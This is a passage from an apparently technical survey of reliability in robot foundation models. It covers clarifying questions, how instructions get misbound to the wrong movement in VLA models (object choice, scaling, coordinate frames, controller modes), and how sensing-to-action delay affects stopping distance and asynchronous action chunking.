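A planner can also ask fewer questions by looking first. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 1, each camera movement carries a penalty of 0.1, and the movement correctly settles 80% of doubtful cases. Looking first and asking only if doubt remains then has an average penalty of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, compared with 1 for asking immediately. If the movement settles fewer than 10% of cases, looking first has a higher average penalty than asking immediately.

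Slowing down also gains time, and a small reduction in speed can be enough. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can rely on only 0.8 metres being clear. At 1.2 metres a second, it needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. At 1 metre a second, it would need 0.76 metres.

A robot can also test an assumption with an action it can undo. If a forklift's estimate of a pallet's weight is uncertain, it can raise the pallet two centimetres, measure the load and set it down again. The test must be safe under every explanation the robot is considering. Nudging the shape in the aisle would quickly show whether it is wrap or a worker, but the forklift must not do this because it could injure someone.

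Or's strict rule for declining lets a robot move only if the movement breaks no safety limit in any state that its evidence leaves open. The rule suits a forklift near people. If the sensors are poor, though, so many states remain possible that the rule forbids almost every movement, and the forklift sits idle.

### Errors avoided per question

In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiments, KnowNo asked 67 questions per 100 jobs and raised the number of correct plans by 25, so each question avoided 0.37 errors on average. Asking was therefore worthwhile if an error was more than about 2.7 times as bad as a question.

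The estimates for failure detectors are rougher because their developers measured alarms without having a person respond. The last three rows below use the detection and false-alarm rates from the drawer task for robots with two different failure rates. They assume that each alarm leads to one question and that a person rescues every attempt that would have failed.

| Method | Errors per 100 jobs without help | Questions per 100 jobs | Errors avoided | Errors avoided per question |
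|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 38 | 67 | 25 | 0.37 |
| Simple Set | 38 | 81 | 25 | 0.31 |
| VLA-FAIL with X-VLA | 38 | 41 | 36 | 0.89 |
| VLA-FAIL with X-VLA | 5 | 11 | 4.8 | 0.42 |
| VLA-FAIL with π0.5 | 5 | 35 | 3.5 | 0.10 |

The 0.89 is an upper limit, since some alarms will come after the cup has fallen. The two kinds of method catch different errors, so a robot could use both. The effect of the failure rate is more reliable. When the robot improves from 38 failures per 100 jobs to 5, the same detector with the same settings goes from giving mostly real alarms to giving mostly false ones.

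People who see mostly false alarms have good reason to stop checking them. If a user of the kitchen robot half the time accepted its preferred option without looking, correct plans would fall from 87% to about 75%, even though the robot would ask as often as before. That drop is half of what would be lost if the robot never asked. A question that names the options, such as "the plastic bowl or the metal one?", is harder to approve without thinking than "shall I continue?". A planner can ask such questions if it has a list of remaining options, as KnowNo does, but not if it has only a failure score.

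Answers also take time. When Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort three toy food items, KnowNo raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76% but asked at 58% of steps. If each item took one step and each answer 20 seconds, questions would add about 35 seconds to every job, and more if they had to queue for remote staff. An arm above a table can usually wait that long. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. Such a robot has to ask before it starts the movement, or first reach a position where it can wait safely.

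## How an instruction becomes the wrong movement

A planner that reports low confidence can ask a person before it acts. Command misbinding, a fault somewhere between the instruction and the motors, often doesn't trigger such a request. The instruction is clear, confidence is high and no program reports an error, yet the machine picks up the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place.

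### Seven translations of one instruction

When somebody tells a robot arm to "put the red cup on the top shelf", the system has to translate the request seven times, and each translation can fail separately.

1. *Words to goal.* The sentence has to become an end state, with the red cup standing on the highest shelf. Other software can corrupt the sentence first. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, report that LIBERO-Plus adds test settings to most of its instructions. One request to fetch soup ends with "followed by view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381".
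2. *Goal to object.* The system has to find the right cup in the image. In a test by Fei and colleagues, an arm told to put the butter in a basket fetched the alphabet soup.
3. *Goal to skill.* A planner chooses among actions such as grasping, pushing and placing. In the fault-injection study *CREATE*, a corrupted planner wrote irrelevant or nonsensical subtasks.
4. *Skill to parameters.* Placing a cup requires a grasp point, a lifting height and a release point. In simulated tests by Ide and colleagues, a model called X-VLA succeeded 97.8% of the time with objects in their usual places. After the team moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres, it succeeded 22.1% of the time, although the instruction, object and skill were the same. They counted only positions that another model could usually handle.
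5. *Parameters to frame and units.* Every number needs a unit and a set of axes. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, which made them too small by a factor of 4.45.
6. *Model output to joint commands.* A VLA model typically outputs numbers between −1 and 1. Other software scales them to centimetres and degrees, then works out the joint angles. If an installer copies the scaling values from a different robot, every movement has the wrong length.
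7. *Command to controller mode.* The same number means different things in different modes. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3°, while the autopilot was in a mode that read it as 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast.

If each translation is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all seven are right in only 93% of jobs.

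A typical VLA model performs the first four translations inside one network, so an observer can judge them only from the instruction and the movement. Ordinary code performs the last three, as it does in a system with separate modules. To test whether the network responds to the words at all, researchers change the instruction and keep the scene the same.

### Tests with blank and reworded instructions

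Fei and colleagues first reworded LIBERO's instructions, often drastically. For example, "push the plate" became "propel the flat surface used for holding food". Success fell by 25 points on average across ten models, a smaller drop than most of the visual changes caused. They then deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on the object tasks barely changed.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletion test in *When Vision Overrides Language* and reported success rates for each set of tasks. The table combines their rates for OpenVLA-OFT with those Fei and colleagues measured for the same model on reworded instructions.

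| Task set | Original instruction | Reworded | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.4 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Spatial | 97.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Long | 94.5 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 53.2 | 10.0 |

On the first three sets, the model did about as well with no instruction as with a reworded one. Each arrangement of objects in those sets usually goes with one task, so the model can infer the task from the scene. The ten Goal tasks share a single scene, so the model needs the instruction to tell them apart. Rewording also lowered performance most on this set. Tolerance of rewording is therefore evidence of understanding only on tasks that the model fails without an instruction. The columns are not strictly comparable, since the reworded set leaves out the easiest tasks, but that would not explain a gap as large as the one on Goal.

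The two teams disagree about the other task sets. Fei and colleagues found a significant drop only on the Long tasks. Fang and colleagues found a pattern that fits the scene design better.

Fang and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o).

Here a is the movement, o the camera image and ℓ the instruction. The first factor is how likely the movement is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the movement. Suppose the image alone makes fetching the soup 99% likely and fetching the butter 1% likely. Somebody asks for butter, and the second factor is ten times as large for butter as for soup. The probability of fetching the butter is then

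(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%.

The instruction has an effect, but the arm still fetches the soup 91% of the time. It also fetches the soup when someone words a request for soup unusually or says nothing.

Other models are too sensitive to wording. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction renamed the object and stated its weight. The success rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, fell from 71% to 12%, and OpenVLA's fell from 81% to 49%. Stating the weight accounted for at most 8 points of either drop. π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original success rate, but it also completes 51.7% of LIBERO tasks with no instruction, so this stability may not come from understanding the instruction.

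The stray text in LIBERO-Plus had a similar effect. It appears in 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks, including those that test moved cameras and new lighting. When Ide and colleagues removed it, the success rates of eight models, among them π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, changed by at most 8.2 points on any task set, so the visual changes themselves cause most of those models' losses on the visual tests. SmolVLA and a version of it retrained on LIBERO-Plus data gained 18 to 52 points from the removal. On the standard object tasks, adding two neutral words to the instruction lowered the retrained version's success rate by 76 points. A company's software could cause the same failure by attaching a job number to every request, even if the robot stayed the same.

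### Tests with swapped goals

A goal swap shows more clearly whether a model follows its instruction. The scene stays as it was in training, but the instruction names another object in it. When Fei and colleagues did this, the success rate fell to nearly zero, and in almost every recording they examined, the arm carried out the original task.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 such tasks, LIBERO-CF, and recorded which task the arm completed. The figures are percentages of attempts.

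| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column shows that the arms competently did something else, so the difficulty of the requested movements can't fully explain the low success. When the team removed the original object from one group of scenes, the three models' average success on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%, because that object had been drawing the arm away.

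Ide and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in November 2026. In each attempt at a Goal task, they gave the model the instruction for another task in the same scene. Every model they tested completed the requested task 76% to 99% of the time and never completed the original one. They did not test OpenVLA-OFT, but the results probably differ mainly because of the tasks. Their models had practised every requested task in that scene, whereas LIBERO-CF uses tasks that had few or no demonstrations there. VLA models can choose among tasks they have practised in a scene, but they often perform a practised task when asked for a new one.

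Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, measured this with scenes that always contain several possible tasks. Their language following rate is

L = S / (S + D),

where S is the share of attempts that complete the requested task and D the share that complete another. Fine-tuned π0.5 had S = 68.7% and L = 92.9% on familiar two-armed tasks, which gives a D of about 5%. The next table applies the same calculation to three models. GR00T-N1.6 is NVIDIA's VLA model, and the last row is an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol without any robot-specific training.

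| Model | Familiar tasks: right / wrong / none | New kinds of object: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69 / 5 / 26 | 19 / 46 / 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 47 / 7 / 46 | 26 / 21 / 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 41 / 15 / 44 | 52 / 14 / 34 |

When π0.5 failed at familiar tasks, it usually completed no task at all. When asked to handle a kind of object absent from its robot training, it completed a wrong task more than twice as often as the right one. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent's performance did not drop in this way, which suggests that its broader knowledge of objects helped it find the right one. It was weaker at movement, with a 13% success rate on drawers and other jointed objects. It also made only 10 attempts per task, compared with 50 for the other models. Attempts that completed no task are ambiguous, because the arm may have been reaching for either object.

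*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) proposes measures that resolve part of this ambiguity. They record separately whether the arm grasped anything, whether it ended within 5 centimetres of the named object, and whether it was holding that object at the end.

Newer models seem to follow unusual instructions better. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model of that name, a successor to π0.5, was trained to move food from a fridge to a microwave but overcame that habit when asked to do the reverse. The model's developers ran the test themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test, and it covers only two reversed tasks.

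Selecting the right object is still hard for small physical arms. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested policies on a low-cost arm. Every policy succeeded in 70% to 95% of attempts to move a pen, but none succeeded in more than 10% of attempts to sort objects by colour. Each figure is based on 20 attempts. Sorting also takes longer than moving a pen, so choosing the wrong object does not explain the whole gap.

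### Scaling, frames and modes

The network can choose the right cup and the arm can still miss it, because the network's outputs are not yet physical movements. A common conversion is

a = low + (u + 1)/2 × (high − low),

where u is the network's output, between −1 and 1, and low and high are the limits of the movements in the training recordings. If those limits are −2 and 2 centimetres per step, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 1 centimetre. With limits of −5 and 5 from another robot's data, the same output moves it 2.5 centimetres, and the arm overshoots.

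Uneven limits are worse because they turn an output of 0, which should mean "hold still", into movement. With limits of −1 and 3 centimetres, 0 becomes 1 centimetre per step, so at 20 steps a second the gripper drifts 20 centimetres per second. OpenVLA was trained on recordings from many robots, so its published code lets the user name the dataset whose limits apply. If the user names the wrong dataset, the code still produces valid numbers and reports no error.

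Retraining can change the limits as well as the network's weights, as it did when Ide and colleagues retrained π0.5 on new recordings. In a separate check, they changed only the limits and found that this could lower success. The new limits were not the main problem, though, because retraining on three tasks with the original limits still lowered success with moved objects by 47 to 92 points.

Frame errors can produce larger misses. Many camera programs measure x to the right, y downwards and z forwards, while many robot programs measure x forwards, y to the left and z upwards. Suppose the camera reports the cup at (0.10, −0.05, 0.60) metres. This means 10 centimetres to the right, 5 above the camera's centre line and 60 ahead. If the arm reads the numbers along its own axes, it reaches 10 centimetres forwards, 5 to the right and 60 upwards. The correct conversion is

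p_robot = R · p_camera + t,

where R rotates one set of axes onto the other and t is the camera's position relative to the robot. Leaving out t causes a constant offset, which is easy to mistake for poor sensor calibration.

A model's internal coordinates don't prevent this. Yang and colleagues' model, MCF-Proto, describes movements along local axes but converts them back to fixed world axes before the robot moves. If an installer mounts the arm a quarter turn from its orientation in training, a command to move forwards still sends the gripper sideways.

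Rotations can also be misread. Programs often store a rotation as four numbers, called a quaternion, but some put the number w first and others put it last. The quaternion for "no rotation" is (1, 0, 0, 0) in the first order. A program that expects the second order reads it as a half-turn, and the gripper tips the cup upside down. Both readings are valid rotations, so a test for impossible values will not catch the mistake.

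A mode error occurs when a controller treats a target position as a change in position, or the reverse. It can happen even when the units and axes are correct. Of the ten models that Ide and colleagues compared, X-VLA outputs target positions and the other nine output changes in position. As a target, the command (0.45, 0.10, 0.30) metres is a point in front of the arm. As a change, it moves the gripper 45 centimetres forwards, 10 to the left and 30 upwards in one step. If a controller that expects targets receives a change of 1 centimetre, it drives the gripper towards the robot's own base. A speed limit would slow either movement but not correct it.

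### One bad plan and many wrong steps

An early error also lasts longer than a late one. *CREATE* measured this in an agent that plays Minecraft, where a language model (the planner) writes 5 to 20 subtasks and a smaller controller takes hundreds of steps to carry out each one. The researchers flipped random bits in the calculations of one part at a time. The controller withstood an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 bits, which is 5,000 times the rate at which the planner failed.

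The planner's larger size doesn't by itself explain the difference. The larger network has more errors per call at any given error rate, but by the paper's operation counts, one planner call involves about as much calculation as 52 controller steps, and a subtask takes hundreds of those steps.

How often each part runs also explains some of the problem. The controller checks the game at every step and can correct a wrong turn at the next, but this agent calls the planner again only after 600 unsuccessful steps. The whole task fails after 12,000 steps, so one useless subtask can use up 5% of them even if the controller performs it competently throughout.

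Internal errors also disrupt the language model more than they disrupt the controller. A few of the language model's internal values are far larger than the rest, and a later stage rescales all the values using their average and spread. In one example, a single error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted everything that followed. The controller's values are more even, so an error has less effect.

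The timing of errors mattered for the controller as well. Errors did little harm while the agent was searching for a tree, but they could ruin the sequence of blows needed to chop it down. A robot arm presumably also has more room for error while carrying the cup across the room than while setting it on the shelf.

The Minecraft experiment is useful even though random bit errors are unlikely to make a household robot choose the wrong cup, and mistakes in the game do no physical damage. The agent's steps depend on its subtask, whatever made that subtask wrong. The experiment may understate how hard it is to notice a bad plan, because a corrupted language model often writes nonsense that software can reject, whereas "grasp the blue cup" looks like a valid subtask even when blue is the wrong choice.

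### Interface checks and read-back

Engineers can prevent many numerical errors by giving each skill a contract that defines the inputs it accepts. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* recommends that the contract specify coordinate frames, timestamps, units, confidence, constraints and failure states. Instead of three bare numbers, the placing skill might receive an object "cup 2", a surface "shelf 3", a height of 0.02 metres and the label "robot base frame". The software can convert a height given in centimetres and reject one without a unit. It can also prevent the skill from starting unless its preconditions hold, for instance that the gripper is holding cup 2 and that shelf 3 has a free space.

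These checks take little computation and run at every call, but they depend on correct labels. If a programmer labels camera coordinates as robot coordinates, the command passes. A command that names the wrong cup also passes, because the blue cup is a valid object too. To catch some of the errors these checks miss, an installer can order the arm to move 10 centimetres forwards at low speed and measure how it moves. This test exposes wrong scaling, swapped axes and most mode errors, and is worth repeating after every software update.

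Catching a wrong choice of object requires a different check. The robot can outline its chosen cup on a screen, name the shelf, and wait for the user to agree. Unlike the clarifying questions a planner asks when a request is ambiguous, this read-back also helps when the robot is confident but wrong.

The robot's confirmation of what it will do must come from the process that controls the arm. Otherwise, a language model might output "I will fetch the butter" while a VLA model moves the arm towards the soup, and the user would approve a correct sentence but get the wrong object. One way to avoid this is to stop the gripper above an object, then show the user which object is beneath it.

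The benefit of asking depends on how often the robot's choice is wrong. If π0.5 needed approval for every job in the two-armed tests, and users caught every wrong choice, 100 questions would prevent about 5 wrong tasks with familiar objects and 46 with new kinds of object. Asking every time would be worthwhile only if a wrong task were at least about 20 times as bad as a question for familiar objects, or about twice as bad for new kinds. A robot could therefore reserve read-back for unfamiliar objects and for actions it cannot undo.

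### Giving the instruction more influence

It would be better for a robot to make fewer wrong choices than to ask more questions. If every training scene allows several tasks, a policy can't learn to infer the task from the scene. Wilcox and colleagues built their training data this way, with a different set of extra objects in each demonstration. On familiar tasks, the models that started from a pretrained vision-language model had language following rates of 71% to 93%.

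A policy trained from scratch on the same recordings reached only 19% on single-arm tasks and 35% on two-armed ones, so varied scenes are not enough without some prior knowledge of language. Adding demonstrations of 736 more tasks did not improve π0.5's success with new kinds of object, which went from 26.4% to 23.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The team did not train a comparison model on scenes with only one possible task, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

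Fang and colleagues found a way to strengthen the instruction without retraining the policy. Their method computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without).

Suppose the soup is on the left and the butter is on the right. Without an instruction, the arm would move 10 centimetres left. With "fetch the butter", it would still move 6 centimetres left, towards the soup, because the instruction shifts the movement by only 4 centimetres. Setting ω = 3 triples that shift, so the arm moves −10 + 3 × 4 = 2 centimetres to the right, towards the butter.

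The best version, which uses a separately trained network to generate the movement without an instruction, raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%. Completions of the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Most attempts in simulation still failed, so the method reduces the habit more than it helps the robot do the new task. On physical robots, success rose by 17 points on average. The method needs a second computation for every action chunk, and setting ω too high would exaggerate errors along with the instruction's effect.

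Rewording a request can also help. *VLA Grounder* (2026) describes a program that rewrites the user's words before an unchanged VLA model receives them. In tests with a physical arm facing three objects, the gripper reached the right one 38 times in 50 with the program, up from 26 in 50 without it. One rewrite turned "the toy baguette" into "the brown round object". That description works only while nothing else on the table is brown and round, so a read-back should show the user the selected object, not the rewritten sentence.

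### Checking the result of each step

A check after each step can catch an error from any of the seven translations. For example, the robot can confirm after the grasp that it is holding the red cup, and after the release that the cup is standing on the top shelf. In the Minecraft agent, checking after 100 steps instead of 600 would save up to 500 steps on a useless subtask, though it would also interrupt some subtasks that are slow but correct.

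The check has to compare the robot's action with the user's request. If the planner has written "grasp the blue cup", a check of that subtask passes when the arm grasps the blue cup, even if the user asked for a different one. The check also needs evidence that doesn't come from the original detector, since a detector that mistook an orange cup for a red one will probably do so again. The cup's weight or the width of the closed gripper can expose some wrong choices, but neither depends on colour, so distinguishing a red cup from an otherwise identical orange one would still require a second camera or a person.

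Even a perfect check comes after the robot has moved. That is soon enough if the robot picks up the wrong cup, because it can put the cup back. But if the robot has to pour a chemical, the check should come after it grasps the container and before it pours.

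## How delay between sensing and acting causes failure

How much the scene changes before a robot acts depends on the total delay between light reaching the sensor and the motors or brakes responding. Inference is often the largest part of this delay but rarely all of it.

### From exposure to motor response

The table shows an invented but plausible time budget for a warehouse robot, in milliseconds.

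| Stage | Typical cycle | Slow cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, counted from its midpoint | 10 | 10 |
| Reading out and transferring the image | 25 | 30 |
| Waiting for matching lidar data | 30 | 70 |
| Preparing the data for the network | 15 | 25 |
| Running the network | 100 | 140 |
| Waiting for the controller's next step | 10 | 20 |
| Response of the motors or brakes | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 250 | 375 |

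The delay starts at the midpoint of the exposure because an image blends light from the whole exposure. The camera and lidar run on separate clocks, so the software holds each image until matching lidar readings arrive. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of onboard computing, reports that uneven scheduling of messages between a robot's programs can add 10 to 40 milliseconds. Mechanical parts can be slower. In simulated tests in *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026), a gripper kept moving for 0.1 to 0.6 seconds after the command to open or close. Doubling the network's speed would shorten the total delay in the typical cycle above by only a fifth.

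Whether a robot stops in time to avoid an accident depends on its worst-case delay, which an average can hide. Suppose 99 cycles in 100 take 100 milliseconds and the other takes 600. The average is 105 milliseconds, yet a slow cycle occurs about every ten seconds.

Jitter, the variation in delay from one cycle to the next, causes a different problem by making a moving arm's position harder to predict. If the delay is always 100 milliseconds, software can predict where the arm will be by then and plan from there. If the delay varies between 60 and 140 milliseconds, an arm moving at half a metre a second can be 2 centimetres from the predicted position.

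An overheated or overloaded computer can slow several stages at once, so the sum of every stage's slowest time may be a reasonable estimate of the worst total delay. That sum might be too pessimistic if the stages slowed independently, because they would rarely all run slowly at the same time.

### Stopping distance

The stopping rule for a car in fog applies to a warehouse robot too. With a safety margin m added, the distance it needs is

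d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is its speed, a its deceleration and τ the total delay. For a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres,

d = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres,

the same distance as in Or's warehouse example. The next table changes only the delay. Its last column gives the highest speed at which the robot could still stop within 0.95 metres.

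| Delay (s) | Distance needed at 1.2 m/s (m) | Highest speed for 0.95 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.375 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 0.63 |
| 2.6 | 3.77 | 0.28 |

The slow cycle in the time budget takes 0.375 seconds, and the robot needs 15 centimetres more distance than in the typical cycle. A robot that set its speed by the typical delay would use up three-quarters of its safety margin in the slow cycle. A separate filter can enforce a speed limit, but whoever sets the limit needs to know the worst-case delay.

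The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. The robot in the example takes one second to stop, with 0.25 seconds of delay and 0.75 seconds of braking. A person walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second covers 1.4 metres in that time, so the two must start 2.35 metres apart. Each further tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to that distance, compared with 12 for a stationary obstacle.

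### Why designs for cloud servers fail on a robot

Much of the software for running large models was designed for data centres, which have ample cooling and can draw more power when demand rises. A chatbot's answer is still useful if it arrives half a second late.

Batching is the clearest mismatch between how servers run models and what a robot needs. A graphics processor (GPU) has to read a model's weights from memory every time it runs the model, so a server groups requests from many users and reads the weights once for the whole group. A single robot sends one request at a time. The server must either hold that request until others arrive, which adds delay, or process it alone and leave much of the GPU idle.

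Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) calculated in *Beyond LLM Serving* that the RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, can do about 164 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 that generate movements mostly do fewer operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits their speed and extra arithmetic power would hardly help.

Memory speed limits how quickly the original OpenVLA can act. Its 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes, and each pass through the model reads all of them. After a first pass over the image and instruction, the model needs six more to finish one movement. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,008 gigabytes a second, so those six passes take at least 83 milliseconds. Jung and colleagues measured 141 milliseconds, two-thirds of the model's total of 210 milliseconds. According to Grover and colleagues, onboard computers typically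 read 25 to 204 gigabytes a second. Even at the top of that range, the six passes would take at least 0.4 seconds.

On an onboard computer such as NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, the GPU shares memory with the main processor and with camera and lidar data. Sensor data arrives in bursts and often has priority, so inference can stall even when the memory is fast enough on average. Grover and colleagues cite tests in which policies that produced about 30 results a second on an otherwise idle machine produced only 6 to 12 with the sensors running. A developer who tests the model alone can therefore underestimate its delay up to fivefold.

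Heat adds to the delay over time. A compact robot cannot shed heat as fast as a continuously running GPU produces it, so the chip lowers its clock speed to avoid overheating. The survey cites throughput falling by up to 60% from its cold-start level. A 60% drop would turn a 100-millisecond computation into a 250-millisecond one. A robot could therefore pass a five-minute acceptance test but start missing its deadlines after an hour of work.

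Saving battery power can also increase delay. When Jung and colleagues slowed the Orin's GPU from 1,300 to 510 megahertz, each computation used 24% to 32% less energy but took about twice as long. A robot would have to move more slowly to allow for the added delay.

### Measured delays and why they differ

Jung and colleagues timed four models that control robot arms, against a target of one command every 33 milliseconds. One computation took 117 to 396 milliseconds on the RTX 4090, at least three and a half times the target, and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on the Jetson AGX Orin.

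Compiling a model, which merges many small GPU operations into fewer large ones, shortened some of these times considerably. The next table lists worst-case round-trip times in milliseconds, with compilation wherever it helped. Each figure is the slowest request in each attempt, averaged across attempts. Jetson Thor is the Orin's successor, and Cosmos-Policy is built on a model that generates video.

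| Model | RTX 4090 | Jetson Thor | Jetson AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 143 | 127 | 207 |
| π0.5 | 136 | 181 | 457 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 149 | 307 | 528 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 443 | 1,023 | 2,558 |

The three leading models are nearly equal on the desktop GPU but differ widely on the Orin, so a developer who compared them only on the desktop GPU could choose one that is poorly suited to the robot.

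Estimates for π0 are much lower. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists them for a robot that needs a command every 20 milliseconds. The number of missed steps is the delay in milliseconds divided by 20, rounded down. The B100 is a data-centre GPU.

| Where π0 runs | Delay (ms) | Missed steps |
|---|---|---|
| B100, no network | 3.2 | 0 |
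| B100 over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 | 0 |
| B100 in a fast cloud, wired link | 23.4 | 1 |
| RTX 4090, no network | 31.1 | 1 |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 | 2 |
| B100 over 4G | 73.0 | 3 |
| B100 in a slow cloud, over 4G | 273.4 | 13 |

In the last row, the network and the cloud service account for 270 of the 273 milliseconds, so a faster GPU would barely reduce the total. That total also applies only if the connection holds.

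These figures are so low partly because they come from a theoretical model of how fast the hardware can calculate and move data. Measurements also vary, even for the same model on the same type of GPU. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 milliseconds, with a single camera image and heavily optimised code, while *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 80 milliseconds. The 136 milliseconds in the table of round trips is for the slowest requests and includes data transfer and processing before and after inference.

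Lu and colleagues found their own inference time of 80 milliseconds too optimistic for planning. It corresponds to two missed steps at 30 commands a second, but on the physical robot they allowed for four, or 133 milliseconds, to cover communication and other overheads. A published inference time is therefore best read as a lower limit on the total delay.

### Waiting for each result

The simplest way to run a slow model is to stop the robot while it computes. Chen gives the example of a robot that takes 20 steps a second and needs 150 milliseconds per computation. After every eight steps it pauses for the length of three, so it stands still 27% of the time. While it moves, it does not react to anything that happens after its last image.

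The alternative is to start the next computation while the robot is still carrying out the current chunk. Lu and colleagues compared how quickly the two arrangements respond to a sudden event. If L is the inference delay and E the time spent on movements between computations, the reaction time is

waiting: between L and 2L + E, on average 1.5L + 0.5E;

computing while moving: between L and L + E, on average L + 0.5E.

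The robot reacts fastest when the event happens just before it takes an image, and slowest when the event happens just after. For π0.5 on the RTX 4090, with an inference delay L of 80 milliseconds and E at 100, the average reaction time is 170 milliseconds if the robot doesn't compute while moving and 130 if it does. Computing while moving therefore shortens the average by 40 milliseconds, or half the inference delay.

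Tang and colleagues report a much larger gain for the same model and GPU, with the worst case falling from 565 milliseconds to 65. Most of that gain came from taking images more often. Their waiting robot carried out half a second of movements between images, while the other took a new image as soon as each computation ended. If the waiting robot had carried out only 40 milliseconds of movement at a time, its worst case would have been about 105 milliseconds by the same formula, although its motion would have been very jerky.

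### Acting on a stale observation

Suppose an arm moving right at 20 centimetres a second photographs a cup 10 centimetres ahead. The computation takes 150 milliseconds, during which the arm moves 3 centimetres. The new chunk specifies a movement of 10 centimetres to the right from where the arm took the photograph, so executing the whole chunk would overshoot the cup by 3 centimetres.

The software can skip the part of the chunk that covers those 150 milliseconds. This works if the arm's movement during that time matched the skipped part. If the old chunk moved the arm along a different path, the arm jerks at the switch. Skipping also doesn't correct the aim if somebody moved the cup during the computation.

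Jung and colleagues measured the effect in 43,200 simulated attempts at LIBERO's household tasks. They started each computation when 10%, 25% or 50% of the current chunk remained. Starting earlier let the arm move faster, and attempts took as little as about a quarter of the time, but fewer succeeded. On the RTX 4090, success rates fell between the 10% and 50% settings by 15 to 20 points for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and by 31 to 49 points for GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos-Policy.

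Their formula keeps the time allowed for each computation constant, at one and a half times the worst-case round trip. In that time, the arm completes 2 movements of a 16-movement chunk at the first setting and 8 at the last. Because these scenes are mostly static, the arm's own motion after the image was taken probably causes the failures.

Speeding up a robot arm makes it harder to track how far the arm moves while the model computes. Chen tested FreeSpeed, a method that makes a robot move faster than its demonstrations, with π0.5 computing while the arm moved. Successes fell from 45 in 50 to 20 in 50. The commands moved the arm at most 90% as far as the software's count of completed steps implied, and the error grew with each new chunk of actions. Adding up the planned movements exactly, at the same speeds, raised successes to 47 in 50.

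Chen's own method also returns the arm to normal speed while the gripper opens or closes, because an arm at double speed could otherwise be 4 centimetres too far along its path when the fingers shut. The method needs no retraining and completed 33% more tasks in a given time with π0.5 than the best alternative. When the objects were moving, it did only about as well as computing while the arm moved at normal speed.

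### Real-time chunking

Many current models, including π0.5, begin a chunk as random numbers and refine all of it over about ten rounds. Two computations from nearly identical images can therefore produce different plans, one passing a bottle on the left and the next on the right. Real-time chunking, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes each new chunk continue the old one. Agouzoul describes how it works:

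1. The software estimates that the computation will last d steps. The robot will carry out the next d movements of the old chunk in any case.
2. It copies those d movements into the start of the new chunk and holds them fixed.
3. In each round of refinement, it steers the other movements towards a smooth continuation.
4. When the result arrives, the robot skips the d copied movements and carries on from there.

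The steering adds delay because it requires an extra calculation in every round. For SmolVLA on an RTX 3090, Agouzoul measured 470 milliseconds per chunk with steering and 405 without. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, Tang and colleagues measured 54 milliseconds with steering and 32 without. A later version avoids the extra calculation but requires retraining the model on chunks whose first movements are already given. It ran as fast as the unmodified model.

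A correction that takes less computation may be enough. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang and colleagues blended the new chunk of actions directly with the remainder of the old one, which added no delay. Without correction, the arm's displacement at a switch between chunks was 1.91 times that of an ordinary step. Real-time chunking reduced this ratio to 1.19, and blending reduced it to 1.04.

All of these versions make the motion smoother, but none updates the image, so if the cup has moved, the arm still reaches for where the cup was.

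### VLASH

VLASH corrects the robot's own position instead. While the model computes, the robot carries out movements that the software already has, so the software can calculate where the robot will be when the result arrives:

ŝ = s + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d,

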